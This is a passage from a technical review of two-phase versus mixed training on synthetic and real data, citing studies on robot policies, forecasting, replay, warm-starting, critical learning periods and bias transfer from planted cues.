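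Policies trained on simulated data first and real data afterwards did worse than policies trained on a mixture. The team found the same in a larger test, with 200 trials per policy, that used a second simulator in place of the real world. However, the mixed policies had an advantage because the team tried several mixing ratios and used the best. Performance depended strongly on the ratio, especially with 10 real demonstrations.

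*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on three harder tasks. Each task had 50 human demonstrations from the target environment and about 3,000 simulated ones, which a program had made by varying another 50 human demonstrations. The two-phase policies trained for about 130,000 steps on simulated data, then about 120,000 on target data.

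| Task | Two phases | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | 77% | 92.5% |
| Tidying away a mug | 21.5% | 49.5% |
| Hanging up a mug | 22.5% | 26% |

Every score is a multiple of half a percentage point, which fits the 200 trials the team ran per policy in simulation but not the 30 it ran on a physical robot. The target here was therefore probably a second simulator. With 200 trials, the gaps on the first two tasks are far too large to be explained by chance in the trials, but the gap on the third is smaller than its standard error.

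The team tested all the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and reported the best score. This raises both scores somewhat, but it also keeps the most obvious kind of overfitting from lowering the two-phase scores, because a policy that got worse late in the real phase would keep its best earlier score. Mixing must have had some other advantage on the first two tasks, unless the real phase was badly tuned from the start. It may have helped because the simulated examples kept shaping what the policy learned from the real ones.

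### Aligning the two domains without confusing them

Lei and colleagues explain the advantage with a formula for the best possible predictor. If a model trains on squared error with a synthetic share of p, its ideal prediction for any input is

r × (the real answer) + (1 − r) × (the synthetic answer)

where

r = (1 − p)R / [(1 − p)R + pS]

R and S measure how densely real and synthetic examples lie around that input, relative to the total number of each. The weight that real data get in a prediction can therefore differ from their share of the training data. Suppose 90% of training examples are synthetic. If R and S are equal, the real answer gets a weight of 10%. If R is 50 times S, its weight rises to 85%. If there are no real examples nearby, the prediction depends only on the synthetic ones.

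What counts as nearby depends on the features the network computes from an image, and Lei and colleagues distinguish three cases. If simulated and real images get completely different features, simulated examples never lie near a real input, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the features are identical, the policy can't distinguish the two environments and wavers between two different movements. The best case is in between. Similar situations get similar features, so the policy can learn from the simulator, but the features differ enough that real examples dominate where they exist.

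This also explains why the robot results can conflict with the theory of linear regression. Li and Zou assume both kinds of input come from one distribution, so R equals S everywhere and r is always 1 − p. The formula then gives the compromise θ + pδ, with its permanent error. A robot's policy can often recognise a simulated image, so it can follow one rule in simulation and another in reality. Neither team draws this connection, but it follows from their formulas.

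Several experiments support this account. In a small artificial problem with about 30 target and 3,000 source examples, Lei and colleagues directly controlled the distance between source and target inputs. This distance explained around half of the variation in the error, and the mixing ratio explained around a fifth. In the robot policies, a small classifier could tell simulated from target features almost perfectly, even where the two looked well aligned on a plot. Policies with more closely aligned features generally had higher success rates.

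That correlation is weak evidence because changing the mixing ratio alters both alignment and success, so the team also trained policies with a penalty that pushed the two sets of features apart. Average success over the three tasks fell from 52% to 47%. This drop is consistent with alignment improving success, but it is less than twice its standard error.

There is clearer evidence that policies need to tell the domains apart. When the team changed only the physics and kept the appearance similar, performance on two of the three tasks was worse than when it changed both, even though the total gap between the domains was smaller. This matches the earlier finding by Wei and colleagues that exact images hurt when the physics is wrong. They also found that a simple classifier could identify the environment from the last layer of their policies with 74% to 93% accuracy. The policies would be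 unlikely to retain that information if it didn't affect the movement.

Wei and colleagues also looked at which training examples a policy seemed to use. For each movement in a real-world run, they found the most similar examples in the training data. Most of these were real, even though the data contained ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. Simulated examples appeared mainly where real ones were missing. However, three quarters of the examples in each training batch were real, which would also make the policy's behavior more like the behavior in the real data.

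Lei and colleagues tried to improve alignment and recognition on a physical robot, first separately and then together. They added an input that identified the environment to help recognition. For alignment, they trained the rest of the features to keep a classifier from telling the environments apart. The table shows total successes across the three tasks, with 30 trials per task and the best of three mixing ratios for each.

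| Training | Successes in 90 trials |
|---|---|
| Real data alone | 25 |
| Plain mixture | 46 |
| Mixture with an environment input | 46 |
| Mixture with aligned features | 43 |
| Mixture with both | 56 |
| Both, with a blended prediction | 63 |

The blended prediction averages two movements: the one the policy predicts when its input identifies the environment as real, and the one it predicts without that information. The combination did clearly better than either part alone, as expected from the account, though choosing the best ratio on the test trials inflates the results of every mixed method. Because this experiment did not include two-phase training, it does not show whether the best form of mixing would beat a well-tuned phase of training on real data by more than the plain mixture did.

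### An abrupt switch in forecasting

A large study of time-series forecasting seems to be strong evidence against training in two phases. In *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) trained five kinds of network on records such as electricity use, traffic and weather. They generated synthetic series from mathematical descriptions of seasons, trends, sudden changes and bursts of volatility. When they switched abruptly from synthetic to real data halfway through ten epochs, the final error was 23.6% higher than with a constant mixture. When they gradually reduced the synthetic share to zero, the error stayed within 1% of the mixture's.

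The 23.6% refers only to switches from synthetic to real data, since the team ran the opposite order separately. It is an average over all five networks, including those that did worse with any synthetic data. The runs also used the complete real training sets, so they don't show what an abrupt switch does when real data are scarce. The description is also unclear about what data the networks trained on before the switch. The schedule starts with a synthetic ratio of 1, which in the mixed runs means equal numbers of synthetic and real examples, so the first half may have been an equal mixture rather than synthetic data alone.

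Cazaux and colleagues blame the sudden change of distribution. That can't be the whole explanation, because every two-phase run has such a change and many of them do well. Five epochs on complete real data sets also repaired surprisingly little of the damage. Perhaps the learning rate had already fallen so far by the fifth epoch that the networks could no longer adapt much to the real data. If this guess is right, the result is a reason to avoid switching late in a single schedule, but not to avoid two-phase training that starts a new schedule for the real data.

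The study's results on constant mixtures are more informative. With complete real data and an equal amount of synthetic data, the average error changed as follows:

| Network | How it treats several variables | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | together | −2.3% |
| iTransformer | together | −1.6% |
| SegRNN | not classified | +6.2% |
| PatchTST | separately | +8.1% |
| DLinear | separately | +19.2% |

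The team's explanation is that only networks which process the variables together can learn from the variety in synthetic series with many variables. The account of alignment and recognition suggests two further reasons. DLinear is linear, so it can't apply one rule to synthetic series and another to real ones, and has to compromise much as Li and Zou describe. A network that processes all the variables together may also recognise synthetic series more easily, because real variables tend to move together and the synthetic ones were independent by default. But there is evidence against this second reason, because giving the synthetic variables realistic connections slightly reduced the average harm, even though it should have made the series harder to recognise.

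Mixing didn't reliably help networks with little real data either. Cazaux and colleagues kept 10% or 25% of the real series and added synthetic ones. On the weather data, TimesNet trained on 10% of the real series plus synthetic ones did about as well as when it was trained on all the real series (an error of 0.2841 compared with 0.2850). But adding synthetic data beat using the scarce real data alone in only 4 of 16 combinations of data set and amount for TimesNet, and 3 of 16 for iTransformer.

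### Schedules between the two extremes

A team can also combine the two approaches by training on a mixture first and then on real data alone. In the linear model, this should work better than starting with only synthetic data when real data are plentiful, because the first phase ends with an error of pδ instead of δ, and the second phase then removes the remaining error.

Wei and colleagues tried this schedule and found no consistent benefit over stopping after training policies on the mixture. They suspect that these policies had already learned what they could from the real demonstrations, and that more training on the same few examples sometimes led to overfitting, a risk the linear theory does not account for. They add that the result could differ for a policy that learns many tasks.

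Replay leaves the first phase unchanged and mixes some of its data into the second. Researchers have mostly used it to stop a model from forgetting its earlier task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the new task, even though the replayed examples make the training data less like the target.

They pretrained language models with 150 million parameters on ordinary web text, not synthetic data, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, computer code or instructions with answers. They kept the total training length the same with and without replay, and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for the runs without it. They measured the gain from replay as how many times as much target data standard fine-tuning would need to reach the same loss.

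A second set of runs used one continuous learning-rate schedule, which by itself gave a better baseline. Some of these runs also moved part of the target data into the first phase. The table compares each result with the baseline for its own schedule.

| Target data | Replay, separate schedules | Replay, one schedule | Replay and early target data, one schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
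| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Early exposure to target data more than doubled the gain for instructions but added nothing for code. Early exposure and replay partly substitute for each other. In the code runs, replay helped a lot when all the target data came at the end, but did not help when three quarters of it had already appeared in the first phase.

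Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why unrelated text helps. Training is unstable for the first few steps after the data change, and replay slightly reduces this instability. More importantly, a model tends to overfit a small data set, and replay limits this overfitting. In their baseline, repeating the target data too many times raised the loss on new examples.

The method also worked with larger models whose original training data weren't available. The team fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 while replaying public text that resembled what the models had probably been trained on. Accuracy rose by up to 4.5 percentage points from 32.9% on a web-navigation task, and by up to 2 points on questions in Basque. Many people download a pretrained model without its data, so they can't mix in the original data, but they can replay a substitute.

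Replay is less certain to help after a synthetic phase. Synthetic data could limit overfitting just as web text does, but replaying it also brings back the teacher's or simulator's mistakes. In the linear model, ending training with a constant replay share of 10% leaves 1% of the squared mismatch, while a share of 50% leaves 25%. A little replay would therefore add little error unless the mismatch is large. If the simulator has the centre of mass in the wrong place, for example, even a modest share keeps training the network towards the wrong push, and the network needs some way to distinguish simulated examples from real ones.

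Early exposure may work less well when real data are very scarce. If 60 photographs make up even 1% of a long first phase, each one will appear many times, and the network may memorise them before fine-tuning begins. A shorter mixed phase, or one that introduces the photographs late, would reduce the repetition. Kotha and Liang had 4 million target tokens, so their gains don't show whether early exposure would work with so few examples.

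### Why the studies disagree

The comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Real or target data | Mixing ratio | Can inputs reveal the source? | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zou, images | up to 20,000 examples, less the synthetic share | fixed by the data | no | two phases, slightly |
| Li and Zou, text | up to 393 million tokens, less the synthetic share | fixed by the data | probably | two phases |
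| Wei and colleagues | 10 or 50 demonstrations | best of several | yes | mixing |
| Lei and colleagues | 50 demonstrations | not given for this test | yes | mixing |
| Cazaux and colleagues | complete data sets | equal amounts | probably | mixing |

How the ratio was set may matter most. Li and Zou let the amounts of data determine it, so when they had nine times as much synthetic data as real data, nine tenths of the updates came from synthetic examples. The robotics teams showed the policy each real demonstration more often than each simulated one. For data sets that differ greatly in size, Lei and colleagues recommend a real share between N/(N + M) and √(N/M), where N and M are the numbers of real and simulated demonstrations. With 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, the range is 1.6% to 13%. Their best policies used real shares between 1.6% and 30%, so it is sensible to try shares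 a little above the range too.

Mixing without such tuning had uneven results in object detection. In *How much real data do we actually need*, Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to find cars and people in street scenes. They kept 5% or 10% of a real training set and filled the rest with synthetic images, using three real and three synthetic collections. Compared with training on the same real images alone, mixing made detections of people more precise in 17 of 18 cases, but in all 18 it lowered the share of cars that the network found. Every synthetic collection had fewer cars per person than any real one, so the network may have learned to predict too few cars. Finishing training on real images alone would at least remove that influence.

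A large synthetic share could also explain the result in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, where two-phase training beat mixing only at high proportions of synthetic data. The permanent error grows with the square of the share, so it would be negligible at low proportions and serious at high ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Having less real data also favours mixing. With a few dozen demonstrations, a network can memorise the real set during a separate phase, and simulated examples in every batch make that harder. With thousands of varied examples, memorisation is less of a risk, and the larger problem is that mixing keeps pulling the network towards the synthetic answers. This would fit both the robot results and Li and Zou's image experiment, in which two phases did better mainly in the larger runs. The forecasting result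 doesn't fit, because mixing did better there with complete real data, but doubts about its switch make it hard to interpret.

Mismatch matters only if the network can't separate the two sources. Kang and colleagues' language models, for instance, did best with a much larger share of rephrased web pages than of generated textbooks. In the forecasting study, series built from seasons and trends, which most closely resemble the real records, raised the average error by 10.5%, while series with sudden changes of behaviour raised it by 17.0%. A teacher that mislabels ordinary photographs is the hardest case for mixing, because nothing in a photograph shows whether the teacher labelled it. Marking each example as synthetic or real would solve this in principle, if the network can use the mark to change its rule and not just to shift every answer by the same amount.

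These explanations are inferences from studies that changed many things at once. A direct test would train on the same data in two phases and as a mixture, with and without labels for its source, and would tune the mixing ratio as carefully as the fine-tuning on real data. Until someone runs this test, the best way to choose for a particular project is to try both and compare them on held-out real examples. A tuned mixture is worth trying first when there are very few real examples and the model can tell simulated data from real data, and two phases when the teacher makes systematic errors and real data is plentiful.

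## When does the synthetic phase leave lasting damage?

The real phase usually corrects enough of the synthetic phase's errors to make two-phase training worthwhile. But some two-phase models end up worse than the real-only baseline, and others score well on average while still relying on something true only in the simulator. Four different failures can produce a disappointing result, and each has its own remedy.

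### Telling four failures apart

| Failure | What goes wrong | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain gap that real data closes | The synthetic-trained model does badly on real inputs | A low score before fine-tuning, and at least the real-only baseline's score afterwards |
| Negative transfer | The synthetic phase does more harm than good | A lower final score than the real-only baseline, with the same real data and equally careful tuning |
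| Ossification | The network learns less from new data than a fresh one would | The network falls behind a fresh one as real data grow, even if the first phase had no domain gap |
| Surviving artefact | The network still uses a regularity that holds only in the synthetic data | Changing only that feature of a real input changes the answer, more often than in a real-only network |

Ossification and surviving artefacts can both cause negative transfer. But a model that keeps an artefact can still beat the baseline if the artefact rarely causes errors.

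Researchers don't always use these terms in the same way. In *Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026), networks learned from simulated option prices to estimate volatility, a measure of how much the market expects a price to move. The simulated volatilities ranged evenly from 10% to 40%, while the real ones were mostly between 15% and 20%. Without fine-tuning, the networks did worse on real data than networks trained on it from scratch, which the paper calls negative transfer. After fine-tuning, they did about as well as the networks trained from scratch, so under this report's definitions the problem was a domain gap that fine-tuning on real data closed. *RealPDEBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical systems such as combustion, also found a gap between simulated and real data, but its fine-tuned networks did better than those trained only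 on real data.

A large improvement during fine-tuning can also hide that the synthetic phase contributed little or nothing. *UnrealEvent* (2026) describes a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Fine-tuning a synthetic-trained detector on 2,436 real images narrowed the gap considerably. But a detector trained from scratch on the same amount of real data scored 0.501, compared with 0.496 for the fine-tuned one, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

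Negative transfer seems to be uncommon when real data are very scarce. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation*, compared training directly on a few demonstrations with first pretraining in a different simulated environment. They tested two kinds of policy on seven robot tasks, one of them with two domain gaps. Pretraining raised the success rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it from 39% to 36% in the other.

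A short training run can hide negative transfer, because pretrained networks learn faster and a network trained from scratch may not have finished learning when the run ends. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) therefore uses the term only where it adds a synthetic phase to a network that already has pretrained weights.

Ossification is the hardest of the four to establish. In the two-direction example, a pretrained model can fall behind simply because its errors lie in directions that real data correct slowly. That example uses linear regression, where pretraining can't change how fast a model learns, so a crossover alone doesn't prove that a network has become harder to change.

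### A robot model that training from scratch overtook

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, report such a crossover. The team, at the University of Cambridge, trained a small transformer to predict a robot's next action, without showing it any robot, real or simulated. The training data came from three abstract generators:

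- random decision problems with several steps, in which a policy plans towards a reward
- random one-step choices, in which some actions suit a situation better than others
- random linear systems, whose state changes smoothly as actions push it

Like TabPFN, the model infers the rule from examples in its input, which here are pairs of states and actions. After training on 15 million synthetic data sets, it chose the right action out of 64 in 16.6% of cases on real robot data. Guessing would give 1.6%, and a model trained on generic synthetic tables reached 3.9%.

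The team then fine-tuned the model on parts of each robot data set and trained new models from scratch on the same parts. The pretrained model did better on small subsets, but on some data sets the model trained from scratch overtook it after as few as 1,000 to 5,000 samples. A sample is one time step, so that is 50 seconds to about four minutes of flight at the rate of the study's drone recordings. The paper doesn't include curves for this comparison, the size of the lead, the learning rates or the names of the data sets where the pretrained model was overtaken.

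The team suggests that the two phases have conflicting objectives. Pretraining shows the model each synthetic data set once and rewards broad generalisation, while fine-tuning shows it one data set repeatedly and rewards a close fit.

Repeating data is probably not essential to the damage. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image networks to convergence on one dataset and then on varying fractions of another, repeating the data in both phases. Pretraining often helped when the fraction was small, but training from scratch did better when it was larger. When the two datasets were dissimilar, training from scratch was sometimes better at every size.

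The difference in objectives is a more convincing explanation. The Cambridge generators shuffle the order of the inputs in every synthetic data set, so the pretrained model can't assume that, say, the third input always has the same meaning. For a single robot it always does, and a fresh model can store that robot's rule in its weights. The study's other results suggest that models trained on real or simulated robots do this. A model trained on three simulated tasks was right in 83% of cases on those tasks and 27% on others. The synthetic-trained model scored 55% and 61% on the same two groups.

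Two other explanations are possible. The fine-tuning learning rate may have been too low for the larger subsets, or the pretrained weights may have been wrong in ways that fine-tuning on real data corrects slowly. Tuning the learning rate at each subset size would test the first. Repeating the pretraining with the inputs in a fixed order would test whether shuffling is responsible.

### Do pretrained networks lose the ability to learn?

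Hernandez and colleagues reported ossification only in their smallest models, which had about a million parameters. These models never caught up with models trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the Python code that a model of that size needs to approach its best loss. However, the team had chosen the training settings for learning text from scratch, and pointed out that better settings might have helped the pretrained models catch up. They also expected that large models might behave differently.

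A follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), tested whether repetition in the pretraining data was the cause, and found that it could be, but only when the repetition was extreme. When repeated tokens made up 90% of pretraining and were repeated at the most harmful rate, the fine-tuned model performed like one 1.6 times smaller. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found no ossification at any of 12 model sizes. Pretraining lowered the loss at every size, and lowered it most at the largest.

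The clearest evidence that earlier training can do harm by itself comes from an experiment with no domain gap. Ash and Adams trained networks on a random half of an image collection and then on all of it, and compared this "warm start" with training from random weights on the whole collection. The table shows accuracy on held-out images.

| Network | Images | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
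| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18 | house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both kinds of run fitted their training images equally well, so the warm-started networks could still learn, but the solutions they found worked less well on new images. Logistic regression, which has a single best solution, was hardly affected. Even a few epochs on the first half of the data did some damage. However, these networks trained without augmentation or a learning-rate schedule, and their accuracy was well below what a ResNet-18 can reach on CIFAR-10.

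Higher learning rates could remove the gap, but the warm-started networks then took as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had recovered by largely discarding the first phase. A gentler remedy, which Ash and Adams call "shrink and perturb", multiplies all the weights by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before the next phase. In the experiments with two different collections, this did at least as well as the better of pretraining and training from scratch.

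The gap was larger when the first phase had fewer images. Together with the result on repeated text, this suggests that overfitting in the first phase is part of the problem. A generator that produces fresh examples indefinitely would avoid that overfitting, but not necessarily the rest of the problem, because the Cambridge model was trained on each synthetic data set only once and still fell behind.

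### Which early faults are permanent?

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, studied first-phase data that lack something the real data contain. They shrank CIFAR-10 images to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. They trained networks on these blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on the sharp originals for 160 more. If the blurred phase lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

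Networks that first trained on upside-down images, or with the class names swapped, soon caught up without lasting damage. Images of pure noise did some harm, but less than blurred ones. The team's explanation is that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blur that they have no fine structure. After a long blurred phase, most of the important connections were in the top layer and stayed there, so the middle layers, which would normally process fine detail, remained weak.

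Every run included the same amount of training on sharp images, so a lack of it can't explain the harm. A falling learning rate can't explain it either, since the effect also appeared at a constant rate. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduces the effect in networks without nonlinear steps, which suggests that it comes from having several layers. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network processed the left and right parts of each image in separate pathways and then combined them. Blurring during early training caused permanent harm, which was worse in deeper networks. A simulator that models a robot's camera well and its depth sensor badly might have a similar effect.

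These results suggest that missing detail in synthetic data may be more harmful than labels that are wrong but consistent. In the earlier robot-pushing experiments, wrong answers did more harm than wrong colours, but those policies trained on a mixture, so the wrong answers continued throughout training. Swapped class names are also a mild label mismatch, because relearning the output layer corrects them. Finally, all of CIFAR-10 was available for the second phase. With only sixty sharp images, even blurred pretraining might be better than none.

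### Longer pretraining and more fragile models

Some large language models also become worse starting points for fine-tuning if they train for too long. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token copy was up to 3% worse at that task and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

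The cause appears to be fragility rather than rigidity. When the team added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Their theoretical explanation uses a two-layer linear network that learns the strongest features of its task first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the squared error by s², but the noise then disturbs that feature too, which adds 2dγ²s to the error. Here d is the number of input dimensions and γ² is the variance of the noise in each weight. If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the error by 0.25 and adds back 0.05. Learning a feature of strength 0.05 lowers the error by 0.0025 but adds 0.005, so the error ends up higher than if the network had not learned it.

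Most of this damage is to what the model learned in pretraining. That is a problem for a language model with general abilities, but forgetting a synthetic task is harmless if only performance on the real task matters. More relevant here, very long pretraining also made small models worse at the new task on two of six data sets, even with the learning rate tuned each time. The longest runs used 128 billion tokens for models with 15 to 90 million parameters, far beyond the usual 20 tokens per parameter. These experiments show that shorter pretraining can be better, but they don't show whether skipping it would be, because none included a model trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data.

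The settings of the first phase can also make a model easier to fine-tune. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning. In most of the shorter runs, pretraining loss was lowest at 0.5 or 0.6, while results after fine-tuning were best at 1.0. Similarly, the settings that give the lowest loss on synthetic data may not be the best ones for fine-tuning on real data.

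### A mediocre policy as the better start

A robot experiment seems to show that too much skill in simulation can hinder later training on a real robot. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-and-Real Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, trained an arm with a suction gripper to pick up cubes by trial and error. They saved policies from simulation that succeeded in 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of attempts, and continued training each one with a real arm. Starting from the 50% policy worked best. The 30% policy took longer to learn the task, and the 70% and 90% policies also did worse.

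Three simulated arms kept training alongside the real one, and all four repeatedly moved their weights towards one another's, so the experiment wasn't pure two-phase training. The team argues that an excellent simulated policy takes longer to reach a compromise that suits both simulation and reality because it is already close to the best solution for the simulator. If that is right, the problem may come from the compromise and might not occur in a phase with only real data. The team tried such a phase only from the 50% policy.

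A lack of exploration could also explain the result. The policies usually choose the action they rate highest, and the team notes that an arm can get stuck repeating a failed move if nothing in the scene changes. A policy that strongly favors the solution it learned in simulation may get stuck more often. Chance could also have changed the order, since the paper reports no repeated runs and training lasted only 270 steps. The result is a reason to save several checkpoints from the synthetic phase and fine-tune each one, as is the U-shaped curve for brackets and English. The result is weak evidence that 50% success, or any other fixed level, is the right place to stop.

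### How an artefact survives

A network that has lost no ability to learn can still keep an artefact of the synthetic data if the real data provide too weak a training signal to remove it. Suppose a network inspects metal parts for cracks. It has two inputs, one for a crack and one for a bright glint, and each is +1 if the feature is present and −1 if absent. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "cracked", and the further the score is from zero, the more confident the answer.

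In the simulator, every cracked part has a glint and no intact part does. The renderer exaggerates the glint, so the glint input is +3 or −3. Each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the glint's weight grows three times as fast as the crack's. Suppose the synthetic phase ends with a weight of 1 for the crack and 3 for the glint.

In real photographs the glint has its normal strength, and it correctly indicates whether the part is cracked in 59 cases out of 60. In those cases the score for the correct answer is 1 + 3 = 4, so the network gives that answer a probability of 98%. In the remaining case, such as a cracked part covered in oil, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, and the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 88%.

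For this kind of classifier, the gradient from one example is

(predicted probability − correct label) × input

On the 59 ordinary photographs, the first factor is only 0.018, because the network already gets the right answer from the glint. For a network that starts from zero, it would be 0.5. The ordinary photographs therefore barely strengthen the pretrained network's crack weight, and they strengthen its glint weight by the same amount. Only the unusual photographs can make the crack outweigh the glint. The table shows how many passes through 60 photographs this takes, with one step per pass.

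| Unusual photographs among the 60 | Passes at a learning rate of 0.1 | Passes at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 1 | about 860 | about 8,600 |
| 2 | about 430 | about 4,300 |
| 10 | about 86 | about 860 |

A network that starts from zero classifies the unusual case correctly after one step if the set contains a photograph of it. If the set contains none, that network can only guess, which is better than being confidently wrong. A random sample of 60 photographs has a 36% chance of containing none. The real phase would normally stop long before 860 passes, and 12 photographs held back to decide when to stop would have an 82% chance of containing no unusual case. Ordinary test accuracy would be 98%, so only a separate test on oily parts would reveal the problem.

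A deep network has far more weights and might fit the one unusual photograph much sooner by memorising it. That would raise its training accuracy without helping it with the next oily part.

### Experiments that plant a cue

The most direct way to measure persistence is to plant a cue in the first phase and test for its effect after fine-tuning. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet. They trained networks on this altered dataset and fine-tuned them on other datasets without the square. They then added the square to test images and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

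The networks were more sensitive to the square than networks pretrained on unaltered photographs. The difference was smaller when the team fine-tuned all the weights than when they retrained only the output layer. After fine-tuning, sensitivity didn't depend on how many dog photographs had contained a square, so a rare artefact isn't necessarily harmless.

The team then put squares at random into the fine-tuning images, so that the squares no longer predicted anything. This removed the effect when all the weights could change, but not when only the output layer could. Fine-tuning on images without squares had not been enough because, by the gradient formula, an input's weight never changes if that input is zero in every fine-tuning example. The real set therefore needs examples in which the cue is present and misleading, since examples without the cue may not help remove the artefact.

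The distinction also helps explain the results of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), which added cues to a large share of the pretraining images. Fine-tuning on clean images generally didn't stop networks from relying on the cue. One exception was a network that had learned to ignore everything except the cue. High learning rates could reduce this reliance, but they also damaged the useful features, so fine-tuning then needed about as much data as training from scratch.

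In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) measured how much real data it takes to overcome a less artificial cue. They pretrained a network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, then fine-tuned all its weights to recognise other attributes, such as bags under the eyes. As controls, they pretrained networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained network made more gender-biased errors than the controls on 4 of 11 attributes.

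The inherited bias was worst when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning images and harder to see than gender. It disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A project with sixty images has far fewer than either number, but it could still change which images it collects. In a test with a widely used pretrained network, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and false alarm rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the share of women to 30% cut the difference to 27 points with no loss of overall performance, and raising it to 40% cut the difference to 5 points with a small loss.

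Omitting cases from the first phase has a similar effect. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained networks on one variety of a category, such as blond hair within "light hair", and fine-tuned them on 128 images in which both varieties were equally common. These networks scored 0.124 lower in AUROC on the missing variety than networks pretrained on it. In a second test, raising the missing variety's share of the positive fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30% closed the gap for 6 of 12 pairs.

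Wang and Russakovsky's findings are closer to those of Salman and colleagues than their more optimistic conclusions suggest. Both studies found that cues from pretraining survive full fine-tuning on ordinary real data, and that counterexamples in the real set can weaken or remove them when all the weights can change. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement between the studies to frozen layers.

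The first phase of these planting experiments used real photographs that the researchers had edited or selected, not rendered or generated images. The same gradients would act on a renderer's glint, so it is reasonable to expect glints to persist as yellow squares do. But the effect could differ in size, since a simulator may have many artefacts at once, none as conspicuous as a yellow square. The evidence for ossification is also indirect, because it comes from ordinary text and photographs. The Cambridge crossover did follow a synthetic phase, but its cause is unknown.

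A project can run a small version of the planting test on its own model. If the designers suspect the glint, they can edit it into or out of real photographs that the model hasn't seen and count how many answers change. The real-only baseline needs the same test, because a small real set can teach the same shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), for example, a network learned to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which the animals' colour mostly predicted the species. The network relied on colour when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animals themselves when it started from ImageNet weights, which already distinguished dogs from cats. A synthetic phase in which colour varies independently of the animal might protect a network in the same way.

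## How should the real-data phase be run?

In the real phase, the weights have to move far enough to correct the faults of the synthetic phase, but not so far that the network loses what it learned there and memorises the real set. Nearly every training setting affects how far the weights move or in which directions. Researchers have tested some of these settings after a synthetic phase, but some of the best evidence comes from models pretrained on ordinary text.

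### Which checkpoint to start from

The checkpoint that scores best on held-back synthetic data may not be the best one to fine-tune on real data. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), tuning the output layers of one network that estimated a spacecraft's orientation from images lowered its error on synthetic images by another 0.10 radians (about 6 degrees), but not on real images. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), detectors for industrial parts scored 14 to 16 points lower on real images than on synthetic ones under a strict measure.

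It is safer to fine-tune a few saved checkpoints and compare the results on held-out real data. Three or four are enough, because a small validation set can't rank twenty.

Such comparisons also depend on the learning rate when each model is saved. At a constant high rate, the weights keep fluctuating around a good solution. Many runs therefore end with a cool-down, in which the rate falls to zero and the weights settle. The cool-down is commonly the last 20% of training, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025).

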